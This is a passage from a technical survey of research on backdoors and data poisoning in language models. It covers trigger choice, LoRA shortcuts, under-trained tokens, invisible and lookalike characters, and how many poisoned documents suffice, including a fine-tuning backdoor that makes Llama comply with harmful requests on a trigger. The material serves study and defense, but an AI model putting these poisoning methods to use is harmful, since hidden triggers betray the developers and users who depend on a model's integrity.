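The new vector also kept working after fine-tuning on clean data. Yang and colleagues poisoned a model with short film-review sentences and then fine-tuned it on IMDb. The flip rate afterward was 98.3%, compared with 34.6% for plain poisoning and 98.2% for the full method of Kurita and colleagues.

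One well-chosen vector is thus enough to control a classifier, but ordinary poisoning doesn't usually put the backdoor in a single vector. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) poisoned 10% of a film-review dataset and measured how far the embeddings moved during training. The trigger's vector moved almost 0.1 farther than those of clean words when training updated only the embeddings, but only 0.01 farther when it updated the whole network.

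Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, found a more extreme case. They trained BERT to produce a fixed output vector whenever the trigger appeared, then swapped embedding tables between the poisoned model and a clean one. The poisoned layers still produced the attacker's vector with the clean table, while the clean layers behaved normally with the poisoned table. In this attack the backdoor was entirely in the layers, and an unchanged embedding only gave them a stable input to respond to.

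### From classifiers to today's language models

Users now often fine-tune large models with LoRA adapters. For each original weight matrix W, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

new weights = W + BA

The rank of the adapter is the number of columns in B. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000. LoRA usually leaves the embedding table unchanged, so the vectors of common and rare words both stay fixed, and the embedding-gradient argument for rare words no longer applies.

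The adapter can still learn a trigger. *TokenScanner* (2026), which deals with adapters for image generators, gives the relevant calculation. For one training example, the gradient for the update to a layer's weights is δhᵀ, where h is the trigger's vector as it enters the layer and δ is the gradient at the layer's output. If training simply added up such steps at learning rate η, the effect of the update on a token with vector h would be

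effect on h ≈ −η × Σ δᵢ (hᵢ · h)

The trigger is in every poisoned example, so its hᵢ is similar each time and the product hᵢ · h is large when the trigger appears again. The payload is also the same each time, so the δᵢ tend to point the same way and the steps add up. Other words vary from example to example, and their contributions partly cancel. This argument applies to any repeated trigger, whether or not it is rare.

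Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Users Beware*, tested it with ordinary strings: dates, country names and HTML tags. They call these spurious tokens because they predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to the task. They define a token as spurious if its presence leaves much less entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in the label than the presence of other tokens does. In the poisoned data from the earlier example, the label has 0.998 bits of entropy when a review contains "film", almost as much as a coin toss, and none when it contains "cf".

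In the main experiment, researchers added a single date to every training review of one class and fine-tuned the model with LoRA. They then added the date to all 25,000 test reviews. When the date had been paired with class 0 in training, the model put 24,686 of the reviews in class 0. When it had been paired with class 1, the model put 24,488 in class 1. The base model had split them 14,003 to 10,997. A date is a more ordinary string than "cf", but it still produced the intended class about 98% of the time.

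This was easy to learn, however, because every review in one class had a date and none in the other did. The model could score perfectly from the date alone. An attacker who can alter only 1% of the data is in a much weaker position. Mateos Salles and colleagues also left every label unchanged, so the date never conflicted with the rest of the review during training.

In one experiment, strings were added to half of one class, and the effect was measured as the difference in accuracy between a test set with the strings and one without. The difference was 12.3 percentage points for Mistral Small, so even a model with 24 billion parameters was affected. It was below one point for Llama 3 8B on the same film reviews. This does not necessarily show that Llama is resistant, because the strings accompanied the correct label, and a model that already classifies nearly every review correctly has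 little accuracy left to gain.

With one string per review, higher adapter ranks made the model depend more on the string. When the strings made up 10% of the text in half of the reviews, higher ranks generally reduced that dependence. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) reports the same pattern for DoRA, a relative of LoRA. It also reports that generative vision-language models didn't pick up a coherent shortcut when the misleading pattern was in the prompt's examples, so the effect seems to depend on training the weights.

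All of the text results are for classification, even though some of the models can generate text. Mateos Salles and colleagues chose classification because it has a few well-defined labels, whereas each step of text generation has the whole vocabulary as possible outputs. They leave generation as an open question, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly answer with a small experiment in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*. They fine-tuned Alpaca 7B, an early instruction-following model, on data in which 1% of the examples tied the name "Joe Biden" to negative answers. The attack succeeded in 44.5% of cases, so a familiar name can work as a trigger in a text generator, though much less reliably than "cf" works in a film-review classifier. The two results come from different tasks, payloads and training methods, so the gap can't be attributed to the name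 being common.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* adds a further complication, as that 2026 paper examines how LoRA backdoors generalise beyond the exact trigger.

### Does a trigger have to be rare?

Kurita and colleagues chose rare triggers because they expected common words to activate the backdoor by accident and to lose their effect during fine-tuning. They didn't test common words such as "the", but they tried the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and these flipped the classifier's label on 100% of negative film reviews. Company names are fairly common on the web but rare in film reviews, so rarity in the victim's data was presumably what mattered.

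Wang and colleagues explain backdoors by duplication instead. Language models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in their training data. In the same way, they argue, a model memorises an element that many otherwise different examples share, such as a word, a phrase or a sentence structure. They support this with a bound on the error. If N training examples contain the trigger and all have the target label, then with probability at least 1 − δ

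error on new triggered texts < error on the N examples + √( (ln d + ln(1/δ)) / 2N )

where d is the number of different models that training could produce. The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over N independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. With a million possible models and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.58 for 25 examples and 0.12 for 625, so more duplicates give a tighter guarantee.

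The bound is too loose to be useful for a real network. BERT has 110 million weights of 32 bits each, which allows so many possible models that N would have to exceed a billion before the square root fell below 1. The formula also assumes that every example with the trigger has the target label. This is true of "cf", because nobody but the attacker writes it, but it would be false of "film". Rarity therefore matters even in the duplication account, because it is the easiest way to ensure that the duplicates all have the same label.

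A rare word is a poor trigger if it appears only a few times in the training data, at least in the setting Wang and colleagues tested. They trained BERT on 6,920 film-review sentences and varied the number of poisoned ones. The attack success rate stayed below 50% with 1 to 25 poisoned examples, but was 89.5% with about 59 (a poisoning rate of 0.85%) and 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%.

Triggers without any rare words also worked. The sentence "I watch this 3D movie" succeeded every time. Its words are common, but the combination is unusual and always came with the same label. A particular sentence structure worked in 89.8% of cases and a biblical writing style in 80.0%.

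In a dataset of offensive posts, the search for duplicated triggers also found three insults that no attacker had planted. They occurred often and almost always in posts labelled offensive, so the model had learned to respond to them as it would to a trigger. Repetition has this effect only when the word appears consistently with the same label. The word "the" is repeated everywhere but normally doesn't flip a prediction, because it appears with every label.

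Even a word as common as "the" can become a trigger if an attacker trains the model to treat it as one. Shen and colleagues poisoned BERT with nine trigger words at once, fine-tuned it on 8,000 clean Amazon reviews, and counted how many copies of each word they had to insert to change a prediction. "The" appeared 40,124 times in the clean reviews and needed 1.72 copies on average, while "useful" appeared 128 times and needed 3.46. If frequent appearances in clean data erased a trigger, "the" should have needed the most copies.

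Words that matter to the task did become weaker triggers. "Great" needed 8.4 copies and "bad" needed 14.8. This fits the gradient argument if we account for the direction of the updates. Fine-tuning changes the vector for "the" in nearly every batch, but positive and negative reviews push it in different directions. The updates to "great" mostly point the same way, so they move its vector away from where the attacker left it. The pattern isn't perfect, since "disappointed" needed only 2.6 copies and the neutral word "one" needed 4.3.

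It is less clear how the model distinguished the attacker's inserted "the" from ordinary uses. The average review already contained five, yet clean accuracy was 94.2%. Shen and colleagues found that the payload appeared only when a text contained enough copies. The attacker also inserted them at random positions, where "the" is often ungrammatical, which may have helped the model distinguish them.

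However, a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data can weaken when fine-tuning changes how the network handles similar words. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) linked each token to the 500 tokens with the most similar embeddings and grouped possible triggers by their distance from the words in the fine-tuning data. Triggers farther from those words had higher and steadier success rates after fine-tuning. This favours strings unlike anything in normal text, such as under-trained tokens or the characters in *BadNL* (2020) that reach the model only as a placeholder for unknown text.

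Rare triggers are a disadvantage when a backdoor has to pass from one model to another through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher has a backdoor but the trigger never appears in the prompts, the student gets no direct examples of the payload. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) compared several ways of choosing trigger tokens and found that backdoors transferred better when the tokens were more frequent in the distillation data. An attacker who expects distillation therefore has a reason to build the trigger from common words, but must then find another way to keep it from going off by accident.

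## Can invisible characters, under-trained tokens or broken bytes serve as triggers?

Researchers have built working triggers from invisible characters, from foreign letters that look like English ones, and from tokens that a model had hardly seen in training. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that planted invalid bytes in a large model's training data, and such bytes would probably not survive text processing. All these strings are further from normal text than "cf", which should make them good triggers, but software often replaces or deletes odd characters before a model reads them.

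Discussions of "glitch" or "malformed" triggers can mean four different things:

- **Unusual but valid Unicode.** This includes control characters left over from early computing, zero-width characters that take up no space on the screen, and lookalikes such as the Cyrillic "е", which most people can't tell from the Latin "e". It also includes the half-width punctuation that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger.
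- **Under-trained tokens.** The text may look fairly ordinary, as in "SolidGoldMagikarp", but the model rarely or never met the token in training.
- **Incomplete tokens.** These hold only some of the bytes of a character. They appear when a tokenizer splits a valid character.
- **Invalid UTF-8.** These bytes break the rules of the encoding, so they don't spell any character.

### How UTF-8 spells a character

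Unicode gives every character a number, called its code point, and UTF-8 encodes that number as one to four bytes. The first bits of the first byte show how many bytes the character has, and every later byte starts with the bits 10. In 2025, 98.5% of websites used UTF-8, according to figures cited in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025).

| Length | Pattern of bits | Bits left for the code point |
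|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 0xxxxxxx | 7 |
| 2 bytes | 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx | 11 |
| 3 bytes | 1110xxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 16 |
| 4 bytes | 11110xxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx 10xxxxxx | 21 |

For example, the logical symbol "∀", which means "for all", has the code point 8,704, or 0010 001000 000000 in binary. Those 16 bits fill the gaps in the three-byte pattern to give 11100010 10001000 10000000. Programmers usually write these bytes in hexadecimal, as E2 88 80.

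The bytes from F5 to FF never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Unicode's highest code point is 1,114,111, and its encoding starts with F4. A character starting with F5 would need a code point of at least 1,310,720, which doesn't exist. Bytes from F8 upward don't fit any of the four patterns. C0 and C1 never occur either, because they could only begin two-byte versions of characters that already fit in one byte. Valid text can therefore contain only 243 of the 256 possible byte values.

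A byte can be valid in one place and invalid in another. The byte 80 is valid at the end of "∀" but not on its own, and E2 is invalid if an ordinary letter follows it.

### How merging leaves fragments behind

A byte-pair tokenizer keeps the old tokens when it merges them into a new one. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains both "TheNitromeFan", apparently a username, and "TheNitrome", an intermediate token created while building it. Once the longer token exists, the shorter one hardly ever appears in tokenized text. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that such leftovers are a common source of under-trained tokens.

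The same process can leave tokens that are only pieces of characters. If a tokenizer has merged E2 with 88 but not added 80, it encodes "∀" as two tokens, neither of which is a character. A merge can also cross the boundary between two characters. Firestone and colleagues show this with the opening of the Rigveda, a Sanskrit text. The passage has nine three-byte characters (counting vowel signs), which an OpenAI tokenizer splits into 12 tokens. One of these, E0 A5 8D E0 A4, contains a whole character and the first two bytes of the next.

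Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, defines three measures for this kind of damage. They come out as follows for the Sanskrit passage:

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 completeness | tokens that contain only whole characters ÷ all tokens | 2 ÷ 12 = 17% |
| Character split rate | multi-byte characters spread over several tokens ÷ all multi-byte characters | 5 ÷ 9 = 56% |
| Boundary crossing | tokens that touch several characters and leave one incomplete ÷ all tokens | 2 ÷ 12 = 17% |

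So most of the tokens in a valid sentence can be incomplete. The token E0 A4 appears three times in the passage and begins many characters in the script that Hindi also uses, so it is very common in training data that includes a lot of Hindi. An incomplete token is a promising trigger only if it is rare or appears beside a token that it normally never appears beside. Firestone and colleagues cite work by Jang and colleagues (2024) on such pairs, called improbable bigrams. Both tokens are incomplete, but together they form valid text that a user can enter. Jang and colleagues used these pairs to cause errors in models that nobody had poisoned.

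The number of fragments in a vocabulary depends on the type of tokenizer. OpenAI's models since GPT-2, Qwen and Llama 3 use byte-level tokenizers, whose tokens can hold any bytes. Llama 2, Mistral and the first three generations of Gemma use byte-fallback tokenizers. In these, tokens longer than one byte must be valid text, and single-byte tokens are used only for characters the tokenizer can't otherwise represent. Gemma 3, for instance, needs three byte tokens for the rare letter "ꙮ".

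### How to find tokens a model has hardly seen

Developers usually train the tokenizer separately from the model and on less text. If a string is common in the tokenizer's data but missing from the model's, it gets a token whose embedding training never adjusts. A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, to one file that repeated long placeholder text to demonstrate the maximum length of a variable name. An attacker could in principle use such a document to put a trigger into a future vocabulary, though nobody appears to have tried.

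In the first of its three steps, the detection method decodes each token into text and encodes that text again. If the result is a different token, the original token is unreachable, meaning that no ordinary text can produce it. Land and Bartolo exclude these tokens and incomplete ones because they can't put either kind in a prompt.

The next step ranks the remaining tokens by their embeddings. Where a model has separate input and output tables, the length of the input vector is a good indicator. A row that never appears in training gets no gradient, as with "cf" during fine-tuning, so it stays at its small starting value or shrinks toward zero through weight decay. Where the two tables are the same, the method relies on the output side. For a token that never comes next, every training step pushes the output vector roughly the same way, so unused tokens end up with vectors that point in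 a similar direction. The program averages the vectors of some tokens that it knows to be unused, calls the result u, and calculates for every other token's vector v

distance = 1 − (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)

where |v| is the length of v. With u = (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) points in exactly the same direction and has a distance of 0, which makes it a strong suspect. A token at (4, −3) has a distance of 1.

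In the last step, Land and Bartolo put the 2% of tokens that look most suspicious into three prompts where repeating the token is the obvious continuation. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% every time. They checked the method on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that the rankings closely followed how often each token had appeared in training. Running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained, and 175 of those were in the most suspicious 2%.

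| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The first two models have vocabularies of about the same size, but GPT-J has 20 times as many under-trained tokens as GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX's developers trained its tokenizer on the same data as the model, whereas GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer. The Qwen figure is probably too low, since 83% of the tokens tested failed and there were likely more under-trained tokens beyond the 2% cut-off.

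Shared tokenizers also help an attacker who doesn't know which model will be trained on the poisoned data. Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2 build on a tokenizer that OpenAI used for GPT-4, and all three have an under-trained token for "ForCanBeConverted". OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to handle many of the under-trained tokens that these three share. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary with different problem tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements.

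More recent models still have the problem. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion parameters. When asked to repeat "Azalera", it answered "saysay". This version dates from March 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but it shows that size alone hadn't solved the problem.

The number of glitch tokens found depends heavily on the test. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 in the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 15% of the tokens they tried, compared with the 20 in the table. They used a single prompt and counted every token that the model failed to repeat. Many of those tokens may have had a fair amount of training, so an attacker who wants an embedding that training has barely changed would need the stricter test used for the table.

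Fan and colleagues also repaired an average of 86.88% of the glitch tokens in the models they studied. They added small LoRA branches to some of the later layers, and ordinary code activates the branches only when the input contains a listed token. The repair resembles a backdoor with a helpful payload, and it changed the tokens' behaviour with less than 0.1% extra parameters.

### What happens to an odd string on the way to the model

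A trigger has to survive text processing twice, once in the poisoned document before training and once in the prompt. If either process deletes it, the attack fails. Even a small difference between the two processes can make the attack fail, because the model is then trained on one string and prompted with another.

A program first decodes bytes into characters. If it finds invalid UTF-8, it can stop with an error, drop the bad bytes, or replace them. The Unicode standard strongly discourages silently dropping them, because joining the text on either side might change its meaning. Most software therefore inserts the replacement character "�", a valid character with its own code point that keeps no trace of the original bytes. A planted FE and a planted FF both become "�", as does any accidentally damaged letter on a web page. A backdoor that responded to "�" would activate whenever someone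 pasted in a badly converted document.

Programs that run language models can cause such damage themselves. In the Sanskrit example, Firestone and colleagues decoded the first five tokens separately from the last seven. The split fell inside a character, which was lost. Several widely used programs for serving models, which decoded tokens as they arrived, had the same fault.

Many text pipelines then apply Unicode normalisation, which replaces different versions of a character with a standard one. The milder form, NFC, joins a letter and a separate accent into one character. The stronger form, NFKC, also turns decorative letters into plain ones, so a mathematical bold "𝐔" becomes "U". NFKC would therefore remove a trigger made of decorative letters, but it doesn't change a Cyrillic "е" into a Latin one or remove the zero-width space.

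There is less evidence about how training pipelines treat control characters. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2's tokens for all the ASCII control characters except the newline look untrained, including the tab. They suspect that OpenAI processed the training text differently from the text that users enter. If the pipeline deleted these characters, planting one as a trigger in GPT-2's pretraining data would have failed. But someone who later fine-tuned the model without the same cleaning could have used one as a trigger, with an embedding almost untouched by pretraining.

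An invisible character in a training set is not proof of an attack, because data processing can also add odd characters. For example, Cohere's Command R models have tokens for the English flag followed by invisible "tag" characters. Land and Bartolo traced these to an open-source program for reading Wikipedia pages, which converted pictures of flags into emojis.

Rewriting web pages with a language model removed most of the nonsense triggers that Graf and colleagues tested, and it would presumably remove most invisible characters too.

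The tokenizer is the last step before the model, and it can preserve or replace a trigger character. A byte-level tokenizer keeps a zero-width space as the bytes E2 80 8B, so the model can learn to recognise that exact character. BERT's tokenizer has no byte fallback, so it replaces any word it can't build from its vocabulary with a single unknown-word token. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks the byte F1, and text containing that byte produces the marker that normally ends a document.

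| String | Text processing | Tokenization | How a user could enter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width or control character | Sometimes survives | Exact in byte-level tokenizers | Pasting |
| Lookalike letter | Survives unless normalisation changes it | Exact in byte-level tokenizers | Pasting, or another keyboard layout |
| Under-trained token | Usually survives like any other word | May split differently after a space or punctuation mark | Typing or pasting |
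| Incomplete token | Survives as part of its character | Appears if the tokenizer splits the character | Entering the whole character |
| Invalid UTF-8 | Usually becomes "�" | The original bytes are usually gone | Only by sending raw bytes or token numbers |

Someone who runs a downloaded model can feed it any token numbers, including unreachable ones. A user of a chat website normally can't, because the provider accepts text and tokenizes it.

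### Backdoors from invisible and lookalike characters

*BadNL* hid triggers inside ordinary words using characters that don't show up on screen. The researchers identified 24 zero-width characters and 31 control characters, leaving out the null character because some Python functions can't read it. To poison a review, they inserted characters into a word at the beginning, middle or end and changed the label.

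With the trigger at the end, the attack success rate was 99.9% on IMDb film reviews, 99.3% on Amazon reviews and 100% on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points on both IMDb and Amazon and rose by 1.5 points on SST-5. The SST-5 model was BERT, while the other two were LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time.

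*BadNL* poisoned 10% of the IMDb data. One invisible character in the middle of a review triggered the backdoor 71.8% of the time, and three triggered it 99.6% of the time. At the end of a review, a single character worked 100% of the time.

According to *BadNL*, a word containing a zero-width character becomes the unknown-word token, which the model learns to associate with the target label. However, Google's original BERT tokenizer code has a cleaning step that deletes control characters and zero-width spaces before they reach the model, so *BadNL*'s BERT result presumably comes from a set-up without that step.

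In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) used lookalike characters as triggers. They replaced a few letters in each poisoned text with lookalikes chosen at random from a public Unicode list of easily confused characters. They tested the attack on three tasks.

The first was a BERT classifier for toxic comments. The researchers swapped letters in toxic comments and labelled them harmless. The next table gives the attack success rate when they poisoned 3% of the training data:

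| Letters replaced | At the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.70% | 68.64% | 85.59% |
| 2 | 94.95% | 94.40% | 92.36% |
| 3 | 98.65% | 96.43% | 94.03% |
| 5 | 99.45% | 96.92% | 95.81% |

Replacing a single letter was less reliable, perhaps because BERT's vocabulary includes some foreign letters, so one lookalike doesn't always produce the unknown-word token. With three letters replaced at the start, poisoning 87 comments (0.3%) gave a success rate of 97.91%, and the classifier did as well on clean comments as an unpoisoned one.

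Li and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model for English-to-French translation on about 40.8 million sentence pairs. The payload was an extra French sentence that directed readers to a website for information about an election. Poisoning 0.05% of the pairs was enough for a success rate near 100%, without lowering the quality of clean translations. That is about 20,000 pairs, far more than an attacker could post by hand. The attack also depended on the trigger's position. A model trained with three lookalike characters at the start of the sentence inserted the payload 99.8% of the time when they appeared there, but only 5.7% of the time when they appeared at the end.

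The question-answering attack needed much less poisoned data. BERT was trained on 92,024 questions about Wikipedia passages, and 27 poisoned ones were enough for a success rate above 90%. The payload was a fixed sentence that the model selected from the passage as its answer, so the attacker had to put that sentence into the passage as well as the lookalikes into the question. In this task, the trigger also worked in positions it hadn't occupied in training.

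At least in the BERT experiments, the model probably learned to respond to the placeholder token for anything outside its vocabulary, rather than to a particular character. This makes the attack easy, since any odd character will work, but it also makes the trigger imprecise. An unfamiliar symbol in an innocent comment could produce the same token. Clean accuracy stayed high because the test data contained few such symbols.

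The success rates don't carry over directly to today's text generators, most of which can represent any character through bytes. With a byte-level tokenizer, randomly chosen lookalikes would produce different tokens each time, which should be harder for the model to learn. One fixed zero-width character would be more like "cf", a specific string that only the attacker uses. Such a trigger should work and be more exact than it was in BERT, but neither Li and colleagues nor *BadNL* tested it. Both kinds of character are also easy to filter out. Li and colleagues expected a simple spelling checker to catch their lookalikes, so they designed a second attack that uses fluent sentences as triggers.

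### Under-trained tokens as proof of ownership

The best evidence on under-trained tokens as triggers comes from work on fingerprints, which are meant to protect models. A fingerprint is a secret input to which only a company's own model, or a copy of it, gives a particular answer. A company that suspects someone of copying its model can use the fingerprint to try to prove it. Technically, a fingerprint is a backdoor with a harmless payload.

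In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) built fingerprints from under-trained tokens. (The name is unrelated to UTF-8.) They found these tokens with a version of Land and Bartolo's detection method, then joined 11 to 15 of them at random to make the trigger and another five to make the answer. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights on this one pair for 30 epochs, which took 6 to 26 minutes depending on the model.

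All four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, learned to give the right answer. When Cai and colleagues drew the tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, two of the four failed to learn the pair. Each model had only one fingerprint, so these results can't establish success rates, but they suggest that under-trained tokens are easier to attach to a new behaviour.

Random strings also rarely triggered the fingerprint. Cai and colleagues gave each model 500 random strings of tokens. Llama 2 wrongly produced the secret answer for 5.6% of them, Vicuna for 2.8%, and the other two models for none. With a fingerprint made of ordinary random tokens, Llama 2 produced the answer for 92.6% of the strings, so it had mostly learned to respond to any random string. The comparison favors the under-trained tokens, though, because the 500 strings came from the whole vocabulary and so looked much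 more like the ordinary fingerprint than like the under-trained one. A harder test would use other combinations of under-trained tokens.

The fingerprint survived normal fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues trained the fingerprinted Llama 2 on four datasets, from school mathematics to multilingual conversations, and it still gave the secret answer after each. They say the same of Vicuna and AmberChat but report no such result for Gemma. The embedding argument predicts that the fingerprint would survive, because these datasets are unlikely to contain its tokens.

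*FPEdit* (2025) tested the method against something a thief might try, merging the weights of fingerprinted models with those of clean ones. The under-trained fingerprint still worked every time at every ratio tested, while the success rate of *FPEdit*'s own fingerprint fell to 58.0% when the clean model contributed 30%. *FPEdit* suggests that the clean model hardly uses the weights connected with these tokens, so the fingerprinted values dominate the mixture.

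Fingerprints made from more ordinary tokens don't always last as well. In *KinGuard* (2026), two epochs of LoRA fine-tuning erased the fingerprints from one such method, Chain&Hash, and made those from another, Instructional Fingerprinting, unreliable. Model merging soon removed both. *KinGuard* used different datasets and settings from Cai and colleagues, so the token type may not explain the whole difference.

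Deliberate fine-tuning can remove a fingerprint that relies on under-trained tokens. *MEraser* (2025) fine-tuned fingerprinted models on 300 mismatched examples to disrupt their learned responses, then on 600 clean ones to repair the damage. The fingerprint's success rate fell from 100% to 0 in all three models tested and stayed there after the repair. The models' perplexity was lower than before, so a thief would lose little performance by removing the fingerprint. Leaving a token's embedding unchanged therefore does not protect the fingerprint from training that changes how the rest of the network responds.

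Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *iSeal* that a company would have to reveal the secret input and answer to prove ownership in court, and a thief could then train the model to forget them. They describe a method called PlugAE that adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding, but a thief could find that token by reading the vocabulary. An existing under-trained token is harder to spot because the vocabulary already contains hundreds of them, but a prompt made of a dozen such tokens is conspicuous. *FPEdit* found that garbled fingerprints have far higher perplexity than normal prompts, so a filter can block them.

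These experiments assume an attacker with full access to a model's weights, so they don't show that an ordinary attacker could create a backdoor during pretraining with a few hundred web pages containing an under-trained token. It seems likely that this would work, since the token would appear almost only in the poisoned pages. But those pages would also train the token's embedding, and after that its advantage over "cf" might be small.

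### Invalid bytes

For invalid UTF-8, even the inference is weak. Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma have tokens for all 256 bytes, including F5 to FF. Land and Bartolo found the tokens for F5 to FF so reliably untrained that they used them as reference points for finding other untrained tokens. The method of Cai and colleagues doesn't depend on what a token spells, so someone who publishes a model could presumably train one of these tokens to produce a payload that clean text would never set off.

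The attacker would also have trouble activating the trigger. A chat website or an ordinary document can't deliver the byte FF to the model, because the software in between would replace it or report an error. The trigger would work only on systems that accept raw bytes or token numbers, and people with such access often control the model already.

If an attacker can only publish web pages, their broken bytes are also replaced before training, so they would end up poisoning the character "�" instead. The bytes might remain intact if a dataset builder skips decoding and passes them straight to a byte-level tokenizer, or uses software that handles errors unusually. Firestone and colleagues advise developers not to assume that a model's input or output is valid UTF-8, which suggests that such cases exist.

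Researchers have documented broken bytes mainly as a problem in model output. Firestone and colleagues prove that any model with an incomplete token in its vocabulary can produce invalid text. They tested SynCode, a tool that forces a model's output to follow a grammar and that treated every token as whole characters. SynCode crashed in all 100 tests when they asked a model for a single emoji. Version 0.3.0, which works with bytes, never crashed. Nobody had poisoned the model, but an attacker could presumably use invalid text as a payload to crash a program that reads it.

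To test whether invalid bytes can work as a trigger, researchers would have to put them in a web page and run it through a real crawler and cleaning pipeline before training. Inserting the byte tokens directly into the training data would skip the stage where the attack is most likely to fail.

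## How many poisoned examples does a text-generating model need?

About 250 documents are enough to make a model write gibberish after a trigger, and this number hardly changes when the model and its training data are 20 times larger. Some fine-tuning attacks have worked with about 50 examples, while other payloads have needed 1,000 or more. In most of these experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. This helps attackers because the training sets of large models keep growing.

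### Gibberish in 72 models

Earlier pretraining experiments let the attacker poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as the 0.1% that Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues used in 2024. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million tokens, or tens or hundreds of thousands of documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether a small fixed number of documents would be enough.

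They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. (Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, because a study of a model called Chinchilla found that it makes good use of a fixed computing budget.) They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. They tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents for each combination, with three random seeds each, which made 72 models.

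Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger ("SUDO" in angle brackets), then random tokens. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size by the end of training, and the threshold for success was 50. The attack also worked with 500 documents but failed with 100. Nobody tested the numbers in between, so the minimum for this payload could be anywhere from 101 to 250.

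The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the smallest model. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the 13-billion-parameter model.

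In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more clean text, which might have diluted the poison. But a larger model might also learn from fewer poisoned examples, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Extra runs at 600 million and 2 billion parameters help separate them. At a fixed model size, a fourfold difference in the amount of clean text had little effect on the attack.

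### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues next tried a payload that requires coherent text. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint about halfway through its original training. The trigger was three Latin-sounding words, after which the text in the poisoned examples switched from English to German.

Pythia was trained for 300 steps at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Each step used 1,024 sequences, so the total number of poisoned sequences ranged from about 300 to 15,000. Runs with different poisoning rates reached similar attack success rates after the same number of poisoned sequences, even though some had included far more clean text by that point.

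The stage of training didn't matter much either. The attack success rate was high after four fully poisoned batches, whether the researchers inserted them after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 ordinary batches. Concentrating the poison this way is inefficient, though. Four batches hold about 4,100 sequences, far more than 250, and runs with more poison in each batch needed more poisoned examples overall. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and each batch provides only one. A real attacker's documents would usually be spread across many batches.

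The number of poisoned examples needed is "near-constant" in the sense that it doesn't grow much with the amount of clean data. Some payloads and training methods may need more than 250.

The backdoor did little damage to the rest of the model. One poisoned Pythia scored within a percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. Near-trigger accuracy dropped somewhat after the poisoning but recovered quickly during further training on clean data.

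The backdoor itself faded much more slowly. Souly and colleagues gave several poisoned models at least 1,700 more steps of clean pretraining. In one set of runs, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop of the same size took longer. Three models that started near 100% declined at different speeds, depending on how the poison had been mixed into their training. A high success rate straight after poisoning therefore doesn't reliably predict how long a backdoor will last.

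### Tens of examples in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used a more harmful payload. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this hundredfold difference barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. A computer search for a simple formula to fit the results gave

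attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, an attacker who wants an 80% success rate needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000.

The formula is better evidence for the shape of the relationship than for exact numbers. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula. The one they fitted to GPT-3.5-turbo's switch to German implies that 32 to 37 examples are enough for 80%, but the experiments required 50 to 90. GPT-3.5-turbo also needed more poisoned examples than Llama for the harmful payload. The reason is unclear because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

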